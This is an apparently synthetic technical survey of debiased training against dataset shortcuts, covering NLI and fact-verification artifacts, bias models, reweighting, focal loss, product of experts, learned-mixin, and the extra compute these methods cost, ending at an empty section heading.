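# The cost of debiased training: extra compute and lost benchmark accuracy against robustness to shortcuts

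## Shortcuts, bias models and the tests used to judge them

Debiased training methods train machine-learning models to rely less on shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Researchers also call it a bias, an artifact or a spurious correlation; "bias" in this sense need not involve prejudice. A model that relies on a shortcut can score well on its benchmark, because the test examples are usually collected the same way as the training examples and contain the same cue. It then fails on data where the cue no longer predicts the answer.

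Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation in the technical literature, encourages models to use shortcuts. It adjusts a model until its average error ("loss") over the training examples is as small as possible, with every example counting equally. If a cue gives the right answer for most examples, using it lowers the average loss, and the few examples that contradict it add little. Debiased training gives those few examples more influence. This usually takes extra computation and often lowers accuracy on the original benchmark, so anyone who wants the robustness has to weigh it against both.

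### How shortcuts get into a dataset

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. The usual training set is MultiNLI, or MNLI, which has about 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of American English. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took the premises from existing texts and paid crowd workers to write three hypotheses for each premise: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

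MNLI's 387 annotators wrote more than a thousand hypotheses each on average, and people who write that many fall into routines. The quickest way to contradict a premise is to add a "not." For the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way," the contradicting hypothesis is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later."

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for such routines in MNLI and in its predecessor SNLI, whose premises are image captions. Words like "nobody", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Neutral hypotheses tended to add a cause or a purpose, and entailed ones tended to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The example in SNLI's guidelines contained some of these patterns and may have primed the workers. Each of the five words most indicative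 of contradiction in MNLI occurs in no more than 8% of the contradictions, so no single word accounts for much of the effect. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found similar patterns even in a dataset that experts had annotated. Physicians produced it from clinical notes, and its contradictions often negate the premise outright or assert that the patient is in good health.

Word overlap became a sign of entailment in much the same way, since deleting words from a sentence is an easy way to write one that follows from it. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and found similar trends in MNLI. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts the MNLI training examples in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The rule "overlap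 means entailment" gives the right label for 2,158 of them and the wrong one for 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"), so a model could learn a rule about negation for them and keep its rule about overlap. That leaves at most 128 real counterexamples among the 392,702 training examples.

These examples are all correct, since a dog is an animal and negating a sentence does contradict it. The problem is how often each cue occurs with each label. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) makes explicit in its definition that a cue may be just as common in later use as in training, but its relation to the label changes. Deleting the cue from the input doesn't solve the problem, because removing "not" from a sentence changes its meaning.

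### What a bias model reveals

Researchers measure how much accuracy shortcuts alone can give by training a bias model, which either sees only the suspected cues or is too weak to learn much else. On MNLI, always guessing the most common label gives 35.4% accuracy. He et al. fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 pre-trained language model that most of this literature builds on, to label hypotheses without seeing the premises, and it reached 52.5%. A small classifier with hand-made features (which words the two sentences share, how large the overlap is, whether "not" appears, and how the lengths differ) reached 65.4%.

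The hypothesis-only figure is the cleaner evidence, because nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without reading both. The hand-made classifier has access to words from both sentences, and those words carry real information about meaning, so it doesn't follow that 65.4% of MNLI can be solved by shortcuts alone. When a bias model picks up useful information along with the shortcut, training against that model can remove both.

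Fact verification has the same weakness. In the FEVER dataset, a model must decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on the claims alone and got 61.7%, against 33.3% for guessing the majority label. BERT might have learned in pre-training that some claims are false, so they also trained a different claim-only classifier to check. It scored 57.3% with pre-trained word representations and 54.1% with random ones, so most of the success came from wording. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims. A claim-only version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, does no better at 61.5%, according to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), while the same model reaches 88.9% when it is also given the evidence.

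A bias model can also be used in training. He et al. (2019) and *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) proposed a two-stage method at the same time. The bias model is trained first, on the same data as the main model. Its parameters then stay fixed while the main model trains, and its predictions determine how much the main model learns from each example. The main model learns little from examples that the bias model answers correctly and with confidence, and it gets close to the full training signal from those the bias model gets wrong. Only the main model is used after training.

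Clark and colleagues illustrate this with questions about pictures. If "green" is almost always the right answer to some question in the training data, a bias model that reads only the question will learn to answer "green". A main model trained alongside it gains nothing from learning the same shortcut, so training pushes it to use the picture. In this form, the method requires knowing in advance what the shortcut is, or at least which part of the input contains it.

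### What to measure, and on which data

To judge the result, one compares the main model with the same model after standard training. Three quantities matter:

- Runtime overhead: the compute, time and memory needed beyond one run of standard training. Common two-stage methods train two models where standard training needs one, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) notes.
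- The change in in-distribution accuracy, on held-out data from the same collection process as the training data.
- The change on out-of-distribution tests, where the shortcut's relation to the label is different. A challenge set is such a test, built so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers.

The best-known challenge set for MNLI is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. Every hypothesis in its 30,000 examples uses only words from its premise, but half of the hypotheses do not follow. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". In some examples the hypothesis is a run of adjacent words from the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced"), and in others it is a whole clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept"). A model that equates overlap with entailment will be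 right on nearly all of the entailed half and wrong on nearly all of the rest. The four models tested in the paper behaved this way, mostly scoring below 10% on the non-entailed examples. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but they did about equally well on both halves, with 75% on entailed examples and 77% on non-entailed ones. Three linguists averaged 97%.

The overall HANS score obscures this pattern because a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with standard training scores 52.4% on HANS overall but 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap cases, where the spread between runs is about as large as the score itself.

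MNLI-hard consists of the MNLI test examples that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best of the three NLI models they tested had 87.6% accuracy on the remaining, easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. They warn that the hard examples may have artifacts of their own, because removing contradictions that contain "no" makes "no" a sign of the other labels.

FEVER-Symmetric contains 956 claim-evidence pairs. Schuster and colleagues took a claim and its evidence, for example that Tim Roth is an English actor, and wrote a second pair stating a contrary fact, that he is an American actor. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs reverses the label, so every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, and a model given only the claim can't predict the label better than chance.

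Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is a dataset of question pairs that a model must classify as paraphrases or not. About 80% of the pairs with the same words in a different order are paraphrases, so word order hardly matters for them. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced pairs in which word order does matter, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". BERT trained on QQP scored 33% on the PAWS pairs drawn from Quora, roughly what a model would score by calling every pair a paraphrase, since only 31% of them are.

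SQuAD tests reading comprehension with questions whose answers are stretches of text in a Wikipedia paragraph. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added to the paragraph a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. One system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but switched to Jeff Dean when the paragraph included a sentence about a made-up "Champ Bowl". Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but Jia and Liang attribute much of that drop to ordinary slips, which lower the score because the procedure keeps the worst result out of several attempts.

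Visual question answering (VQA) has a similar problem because many questions have a typical answer. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) re-divided the VQA data so that typical answers differ between training and test. They named the new split VQA-CP, for "changing priors". The most common answer to "what sport" questions is tennis in training and skiing in the test. A model that never sees the image drops from 43.0% on the original split to 16.0% on VQA-CP.

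Image classification mostly uses a different measure, worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Label and background together define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Standard training produced perfect accuracy on every group in the training data, but accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

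Worst-group accuracy can also be measured on text. Sagawa and colleagues divided MNLI into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present, and a model with standard training scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still reports average and worst-group accuracy side by side, and adds a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

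The table gives scores after standard training, before any debiasing. The MNLI-hard row comes from Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*.

| Test pair | Model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI / HANS, non-entailed overlap cases | BERT | 84.6% | 9.5% | *UNMASK* |
| MNLI / MNLI-hard | BERT | 84.6% | 76.8% | Utama and colleagues |
| FEVER / FEVER-Symmetric | BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | Schuster and colleagues |
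| QQP / PAWS | BERT | over 90% | 33% | Zhang and colleagues |
| SQuAD / Adversarial SQuAD (F1, overlap with the correct answer) | average of 16 models | 75.4 | 36.4 | Jia and Liang |
| VQA v2 / VQA-CP v2 (separate training runs) | winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 59.7% | 36.3% | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Waterbirds, average / worst group | ResNet50 | 97.3% | 60.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |

The size of the drop in accuracy depends heavily on how the test was made. BERT scores about eight points lower on MNLI-hard, which consists of ordinary MNLI sentences. The HANS cases concentrate on one failure, and BERT gets almost none of them right.

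Adding counterexamples to the training data is often an easy way to repair the failure. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data and raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 33% to 85%, with no loss on QQP. But such data can be expensive to produce, and it may not help with kinds of sentence it leaves out. Schuster and colleagues ruled out a large symmetric training set because of the cost. Debiased training tries to repair the failure using only the existing data.

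Researchers first measured the trade-off between robustness and in-distribution accuracy on these benchmarks, mostly with BERT and models of its generation. The benchmarks do not show the present state of AI. BERT learned NLI from MNLI's own training examples, including the crowd workers' habits, whereas a large language model can attempt the task without such training. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests open-weight models in this way and also covers hosted models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which score 81.5% and 74.2% on intact MNLI items. Researchers still use the older datasets to study the trade-off. For example, *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) uses MNLI, FEVER and QQP to look for the largest reduction in shortcut reliance that lowers accuracy by less than two points.

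## How a bias model changes what the main model learns from

Once the bias model has fixed predictions, debiasing methods use them to change the loss on each training example. Let p(k) be the probability that the main model gives to label k, b(k) the probability that the bias model gives to it, and y the true label. The loss on one example under standard training is

−log p(y)

It is zero when the main model gives the true label a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

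Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. This comparison needs only the gradient for the scores that the model computes for the labels just before it turns them into probabilities. A training step pushes the true label's score up in proportion to 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives that label, and pushes every other label's score down in proportion to its own probability, p(k). The "gradient factor" here is 1 − p(y). It is 0.5 if the model gives the true label a probability of 0.5, and close to zero if the model is nearly certain of the right answer.

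The bias model adds knowledge that the training data lack. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nuisances via Negativa* that some knowledge of this kind is necessary. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of data distributions that differ only in how the shortcut relates to the label. A single model could be 90% accurate on every distribution in the family, but if the algorithm sees only inputs and labels from one of them, it does no better than chance on another.

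### Reweighting and debiased focal loss

The simplest method, example reweighting, multiplies the loss by one minus the bias model's probability for the true label:

−(1 − b(y)) × log p(y)

An example keeps a tenth of its weight if the bias model assigns 90% probability to the true label, and nearly all of its weight if that probability is only 5%.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, added an exponent, γ, and called the result debiased focal loss:

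−(1 − b(y))^γ × log p(y)

Debiased focal loss is named after focal loss, an earlier method that puts less weight on examples the classifier already gets right. The debiased version uses the bias model to set the weights instead. Setting γ = 0 gives standard training, γ = 1 gives example reweighting, and larger values reduce the weight of shortcut-solvable examples more sharply. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set γ to 2 in all their experiments.

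Both methods use only the bias model's probability for the true label and ignore how it divides the rest. This matters when a shortcut rules out one answer without showing which of the others is right. Clark and colleagues built such a case by adding a digit to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. The digit stood for the true label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one of the three labels and left two. The bias model gave the true label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so almost all examples got the same weight. Reweighting scored 70.4% on data where the digit was random, little better than standard training at 68.1%, while product of experts scored 77.3%.

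### Product of experts

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

e(k) = p(k) × b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) × b(j)

The sum in the denominator runs over all labels j. The loss, −log e(y), measures the error of the combined prediction, but training updates only the main model's parameters.

To find the gradient, write s(k) for the main model's score for label k, so that p(k) is proportional to exp s(k). The loss becomes

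−log e(y) = −log b(y) − s(y) + log Σⱼ b(j) × exp s(j)

The first term is constant because the bias model is fixed. Differentiating the second with respect to s(k) gives −1 for the true label and 0 for the others. Differentiating the third gives e(k). The gradient is therefore e(k) − 1 for the true label and e(k) for every other label. This is the same form as the gradient of standard training, but with the product's probabilities in place of the main model's. The gradient factor is now 1 − e(y).

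If the bias model is right and fully certain, b(y) is 1 and all the other b(k) are 0, so e(y) is 1 whatever the main model predicts. The gradient is then zero, and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the bias model is right but gives the true label a probability of only 0.5, a good part of the gradient remains. If the bias model is uniform, b(k) is the same for every label and cancels out, so e equals p and the gradient is the ordinary one.

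He et al. reach the same limits by splitting the training objective into the ordinary log-probability, log p(y), and a penalty on the overlap between the two models' predictions. When the bias model is right and certain, the gradient of the penalty exactly cancels the ordinary gradient. They note that if this happens for every training example, the main model receives no gradient, and only additional data or other information can correct the shortcut.

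The main model therefore learns most from examples that the bias model gets wrong with high confidence. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) examined these examples in MNLI. Their bias model was a version of BERT with 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model, and they did not specify in advance which shortcuts it should learn. They sorted by hand the 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with the highest confidence. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment for 51%, most with high word overlap between the premise and hypothesis. These are counterexamples to the two best-known shortcuts in the dataset.

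### A worked example

Suppose the main model gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is the true label. Under standard training, the gradient factor is 0.5.

If the bias model gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the three products are 0.45, 0.015 and 0.01. They add up to 0.475, so the combination gives the true label 0.45 / 0.475, or about 0.95, and the gradient factor falls to about 0.05. If the bias model gives 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the products are 0.025, 0.27 and 0.01. The combination then gives the true label about 0.08, and the gradient factor rises to about 0.92.

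The table's entries for reweighting and focal loss are the ordinary factor of 0.5 multiplied by the example's weight. From the top row to the bottom, the weights are 0.1, 0.67 and 0.95 for reweighting, and the squares of those values for focal loss with γ = 2.

| Bias model's probabilities (first label true) | Standard training | Reweighting | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
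| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The ratio between the rows matters more than the absolute values, because a higher learning rate can make up for a loss that is smaller everywhere. Under reweighting, the example that contradicts the shortcut has 9.5 times the influence of the one that confirms it. The ratio is about 17 under product of experts and about 90 under focal loss.

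Product of experts also changes the direction of the update. Reweighting only scales the whole gradient, so in the bottom row it still pushes the second and third labels down in the ratio 0.3 to 0.2, as standard training does. Product of experts pushes the second label, the one the shortcut suggests, down by 0.89 and the third by only 0.03.

Under product of experts, the gradient factor also depends on how much the main model has learned. Suppose the main model improves until it gives the true label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, while the bias model stays confidently wrong. The factor is now 0.1 under standard training and slightly lower under reweighting. Under product of experts it is still 0.51, because the bias model's error lowers the combined probability of the true label to 0.49. Sanh and colleagues observe that the main model keeps receiving gradient from such an example even when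 it classifies the example correctly.

Some methods called product of experts reweight examples instead of multiplying predictions. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) weights each example by 1 divided by the bias model's highest probability raised to the power of 1.5, whether or not that probability belongs to the true label. Before rescaling, the weight is about 1.2 in the top and bottom rows of the table and about 5.2 in the middle row. An example that the bias model gets confidently wrong therefore counts as little as one it gets confidently right, even though it is the most useful counterexample available.

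### How much of the shortcut each weight removes

Suppose 100 training examples share a cue, and 90 have the first label while 5 have each of the other two labels. A bias model that has learned this pattern gives the three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 on every example. Under standard training, examples with the first label carry 90% of the group's weight, so the cue is strong evidence for that label.

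Reweighting lowers their share to 49%. If the three labels are equally common in the whole dataset, the cue is still evidence for the first label, but much weaker evidence than before. Debiased focal loss with γ = 2 lowers the share to 9%, which makes the cue evidence against that label. In this group, removing the association exactly would take an exponent between 1 (reweighting) and 2.

Puli and colleagues weight each example by P(y) / P(y | cue), where P(y) is how common the label is overall and P(y | cue) is how common it is among examples with that cue. This makes label and shortcut independent in the weighted data. In the group above, each label gets exactly a third of the total weight. The weight is never zero, so the main model learns something from every example. But the few counterexamples get very large weights, here 6.7 against 0.37 for the rest, so a handful of mislabelled ones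 could have a large influence.

### The independence assumption behind the product

Product of experts aims at the same target without explicit weights, but it needs an assumption to get there. Divide the input into the cue and the rest. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | cue, rest) ∝ P(y | rest) × P(cue | y, rest)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Now assume that the cue and the rest are conditionally independent given the label. Once the label is known, in other words, the rest of the input carries no further information about the cue. The last factor then simplifies to P(cue | y), and a second use of Bayes' rule gives

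P(y | cue, rest) ∝ P(y | rest) × P(y | cue) / P(y)

Training fits the product to the left-hand side. The bias model supplies P(y | cue), so the main model learns P(y | rest), the prediction one would make without the shortcut. Clark and colleagues leave out the division by P(y). For MNLI, they do so because the three labels are about equally common.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) generalize the result in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*. For any bias model prediction b(y), the best possible main model under this loss gives a prediction proportional to P(y | input) / b(y). Weighting each example by 1 / b(y) leads to the same optimum. Dividing by b(y) leaves the intended prediction only if the independence assumption holds and the bias model's probabilities are accurate.

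An overconfident bias model makes the division overcorrect. Suppose there are two equally common labels, the cue supports the first with a probability of 0.8, and the rest of the input supports it with 0.7. Together they give it about 0.90. Dividing by an accurate bias model's probabilities recovers the 0.7. If the bias model gives the first label 0.95 instead of 0.8, the division returns 0.33, and the main model picks the wrong label even though the cue and the rest of the input both supported the right one. Xiong and colleagues proved for the two-label case that beyond some threshold, the larger the error in the bias model's probabilities, the less often the main model makes the intended prediction. They also found that the usual bias models for MNLI and FEVER give inaccurate probabilities.

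The independence assumption is harder to check and often doubtful in language, because a cue such as "not" is also part of the sentence's meaning. To test what happens when the assumption fails, Clark and colleagues made a synthetic dataset called "Dependent", again by adding digits to MNLI hypotheses. In 80% of the training examples, the digit at the start matched the label 90% of the time, and the hypothesis ended with a "0". In the other 20%, the starting digit was random, and the hypothesis ended with a "1". The bias model received only the starting digit, but the main model received the whole hypothesis, so it could learn that a "1" at the end marks examples where the bias model is unreliable.

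In product of experts, the main model cannot switch off the bias model. On examples ending in "1", the starting digit was random, so the label it suggested should have received a probability of about 33%. But the bias model's prediction still entered the product, and the main model learned to cancel it by giving that label less probability, 22.5% on average. This helps while the two models are combined, but the main model is used alone after training, and it then gives the suggested label too little probability.

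### Learned-mixin

Clark and colleagues' answer was learned-mixin, which lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias model on each input x. It raises the bias model's probabilities to a power g(x) before multiplying:

e(k) ∝ p(k) × b(k)^g(x)

With g(x) = 1 this is product of experts, and with g(x) = 0 the bias model has no effect. The gate is g(x) = log(1 + exp(v · h)), where h is the list of numbers in the main model's last hidden layer, from which it calculates its scores, and v is a list of weights it learns along with its other parameters. This form keeps g(x) positive, so the main model cannot use the gate to reverse the effect of the bias model's predictions.

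On the Dependent data, the gate worked as intended. It was 0.00 when the final digit marked the bias model as unreliable and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The label indicated by the random digit got 34.5%. On visual question answering data, the gate tended to be higher where the bias model's answers were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

But the gate also provides an easy way out. The main model can learn the shortcut itself and set g(x) close to zero, which brings back standard training. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

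λ × H(q), with q(k) ∝ b(k)^g(x)

Here q is the bias model's prediction after gating, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and H(q) = −Σₖ q(k) × log q(k) is the entropy, which is highest when q is uniform. A gate near zero makes q nearly uniform, so the penalty pushes the gate up.

On SQuAD, the penalty raised the average gate from 0.13 to 5.16 with one of Clark and colleagues' bias models. In the worked example above, where the bias model gives 0.9 to the true label, a gate of 0.13 would leave the gradient factor at 0.41, not far from the ordinary 0.5. The penalty strength they chose ranged from 0.005 on some of the synthetic data to 2.0 on SQuAD. They had no suitable development data, so they chose it using the out-of-distribution test sets themselves, which they acknowledge as an important caveat. Because the gate can take different values, the bias model's predictions no longer determine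 the best main model, and Xiong and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover learned-mixin.

An exponent on the bias model's probabilities can also follow a fixed schedule. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) starts it at 1 and lowers it steadily during training. If it reached 0, the bias model's predictions would be uniform and the loss would be the standard one. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) instead tries to make the independence assumption true. It trains a small and a large model together, each with a final classifier fitted separately to predict the label. Information that both models hold then counts twice in the product of their predictions, so removing it from one of them can lower the loss.

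### Deleting examples and erasing features

All of these methods keep every example in the training set and every word in the input. Utama and colleagues object that down-weighting still reduces what a model can learn from examples that a shortcut can solve. Their method, confidence regularisation, instead trains the main model to be less confident on those examples.

Deletion is a cruder version of the same idea, in which the main model trains only on the examples that the bias model gets wrong. He and colleagues show that deletion and product of experts would be equivalent if the bias model were certain and right on the shortcut examples and gave every label equal probability on all the others. Real bias models are partly confident on most examples, but deletion either keeps or drops each example, however confident the bias model is. Deletion also reverses the shortcut, because in the group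 of 100 examples above it would remove all 90 with the first label, and no remaining example with the cue would have that label.

He et al. observed this reversal when they used their hand-made word-overlap classifier as the bias model. They tested BERT on the HANS cases in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order. After standard training, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 67.2 for entailment and 7.8 for non-entailment. After deletion, the scores were 10.0 and 66.0, so BERT had mostly replaced one rule with its opposite. Their version of product of experts, with the same bias model, scored 77.4 and 70.9. Accuracy on MNLI itself also fell to 51.7% with deletion, compared with 81.7% for product of experts.

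Erasure changes the model's representation, the internal numbers that encode an input. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, define concept erasure as removing a target concept from a representation while preserving the other information. They say this is difficult because the target is often correlated with other concepts in the representation, and removing it can damage them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raise the same objection to erasing the cues in a hypothesis, since the full task may require them.

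Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, tried erasure on SNLI. They attached a second classifier that predicted the label from the encoded hypothesis alone, and reversed its gradient before it reached the encoder, so that the encoder learned to make this classifier fail. The classifier did fail, but when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, the new one did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. The shortcut was still in the representation, and only the classifier used in training could no longer use it. A second technique, which paired hypotheses with random premises and reversed the gradient for those pairs, removed more of the shortcut but lowered test accuracy from 84.2% to 78.3%, and accuracy on the hard subset of SNLI from 68.0% to 55.6%.

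Down-weighting does not erase the shortcut either, and may make it easier to extract from the main model's representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained linear classifiers to detect from BERT's representations whether, for example, all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. They used a compression score to measure how easily the classifiers could extract this information, with higher scores meaning easier extraction. For word overlap in MNLI, the score was 1.9 before fine-tuning, 3.2 after standard training and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiased training. It rose as they increased γ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4. In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the shortcut was easier to extract from the more robust models, though each comparison covered only six to eight models.

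A model may need to recognise a cue to avoid following it. In the Dependent test, for example, the main model had to read the starting digit to cancel the bias model's prediction. Mendelson and Belinkov say that the extra information is not necessarily bad, since a more detailed understanding of negation might help a model generalise. But someone who needs an attribute, such as a person's gender, to be absent from the representation cannot rely on down-weighting to remove it.

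## The extra compute a bias model requires

A method that down-weights examples needs the bias model's prediction for each one. This requires training the bias model, running it on the training data and, in some methods, continuing to train it alongside the main model. For a single run, the extra compute can be between a few percent and more than 100% of the compute used for standard training. Tuning the method can require far more extra compute than a single run does.

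### Counting forward and backward passes

A training step has a forward pass, in which the model calculates its prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, because each layer needs one set of gradients for its own parameters and another to hand down to the layer below. If a forward pass on one example costs F, both passes together cost about 3F. Standard training on n examples for T epochs (complete trips through the training data) therefore costs

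3TnF

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses this estimate to calculate that methods that train two models of the same size for T epochs each require 6TnF of compute, twice as much as standard training.

The extra compute depends on how large the bias model is, how long it trains and how the main model gets the bias model's predictions. Suppose the bias model's forward pass uses a fraction r of the compute of the main model's, and the bias model trains for S epochs. Training the bias model alone then takes 3SrnF.

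- If researchers run the finished bias model once over the training set and store ("cache") its predictions, they pay another rnF. The total is 3TnF + 3SrnF + rnF.
- If they run the frozen bias model again at every step of the main model's training, they pay for T trips through the data instead of one, and the last term becomes TrnF.
- If both models train together, the bias model needs a forward and a backward pass at every step but no training beforehand. The total is 3TnF + 3TrnF.

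The table gives these totals as multiples of standard training when both models train for four epochs. It compares a bias model as large as the main model with the pair Sanh and colleagues used, in which the bias model, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters and the main model, BERT-base, has 110 million.

| How the main model gets the predictions | Bias model of the same size (r = 1) | TinyBERT beside BERT-base (r = 0.036) |
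|---|---|---|
| Cached after one trip through the data | 2.08 | 1.04 |
| Frozen bias model run at every step | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| Both models trained together | 2.00 | 1.04 |

A full-size bias model uses the most compute when it runs at every training step, because the frozen model repeats the same calculations in each epoch. Caching its predictions avoids the repetition and gives the same result as long as the inputs stay the same, as they do with MNLI's sentence pairs. Image classifiers are often trained on a different random crop or rotation of each picture in every epoch, and a cached prediction is then only an approximation.

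The choice hardly matters with TinyBERT. The value of 0.036 is the ratio of the parameter counts, which overstates TinyBERT's share of the computation because most of its parameters are in the table that converts words into numbers, and a forward pass only looks up entries in that table. TinyBERT has two layers that represent each word with 128 numbers, while BERT-base has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers. Counting only the multiplications in those layers gives an r of about 0.005. The time saved will be smaller than this suggests because such a small model can't fully use a modern GPU.

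The bias models in He and colleagues' experiments cover most of this range. One is a full BERT that reads only the hypothesis, so its inputs are shorter and r is below 1. The others are single-layer classifiers on top of word representations, which need almost no compute compared with BERT.

Cached predictions can also be reused, so training the main model ten times, with different settings or random seeds, requires training the bias model only once. With a full-size bias model, the overhead falls from 108% of the compute for standard training in a single run to about 11% per run over ten runs. Joint training takes twice the compute of standard training on every run.

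The bias model can also stop training early, because networks tend to learn shortcuts before harder features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* trains it for only a tenth of the main model's epochs, for a total of 3.3TnF. This total excludes the frozen bias model's forward passes during the main model's training. Running the bias model at every step would raise the total to 4.3TnF, while caching its outputs would keep it close to 3.3TnF.

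### LfF and JTT

LfF ("learning from failure") and JTT ("just train twice") are common points of comparison in image classification, and neither requires a description of the shortcut. LfF trains two networks of the same size together, so the count of 6TnF fits it well. Its bias model uses a loss that favours easy examples, for which Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, give the formula

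(1 − b(y)^q) / q

where b(y) is again the bias model's probability for the true label. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by b(y)^q. With q = 0.7, an example keeps 93% of its gradient if b(y) is 0.9 but only 12% if b(y) is 0.05. The bias model therefore concentrates on examples that it already finds easy, and in a dataset with a strong shortcut, those are mostly the ones that the shortcut solves.

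The main model's loss on each example then gets the weight

w = L_b / (L_b + L_m)

where L_b and L_m are the ordinary losses of the bias model and the main model. Suppose the main model gives the true label a probability of 0.5. The weight is 0.13 if the bias model gives it 0.9, and 0.81 if the bias model gives it 0.05. Both losses change at every step, so LfF can't use cached predictions.

JTT trains a bias model for a few epochs and records which examples it gets wrong. It then trains the main model from scratch with more weight on those examples. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, followed JTT's official implementation, which builds a new training set containing each misclassified example λ times. If the bias model gets a fraction m of the examples wrong, the new set has

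n × (1 + m × (λ − 1))

examples. With m = 0.01 and λ = 10, it is only 9% larger than the original. With m = 0.05 and λ = 50, it is 3.45 times as large, and each epoch of the main model's training takes 3.45 times as long. If the bias model trains for a tenth of the main model's epochs, the whole procedure costs 1.19 times as much as standard training in the first case and 3.55 times as much in the second. The standard figure of 6TnF for two-stage methods can therefore be far too high for JTT or far too low.

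### Measured training times

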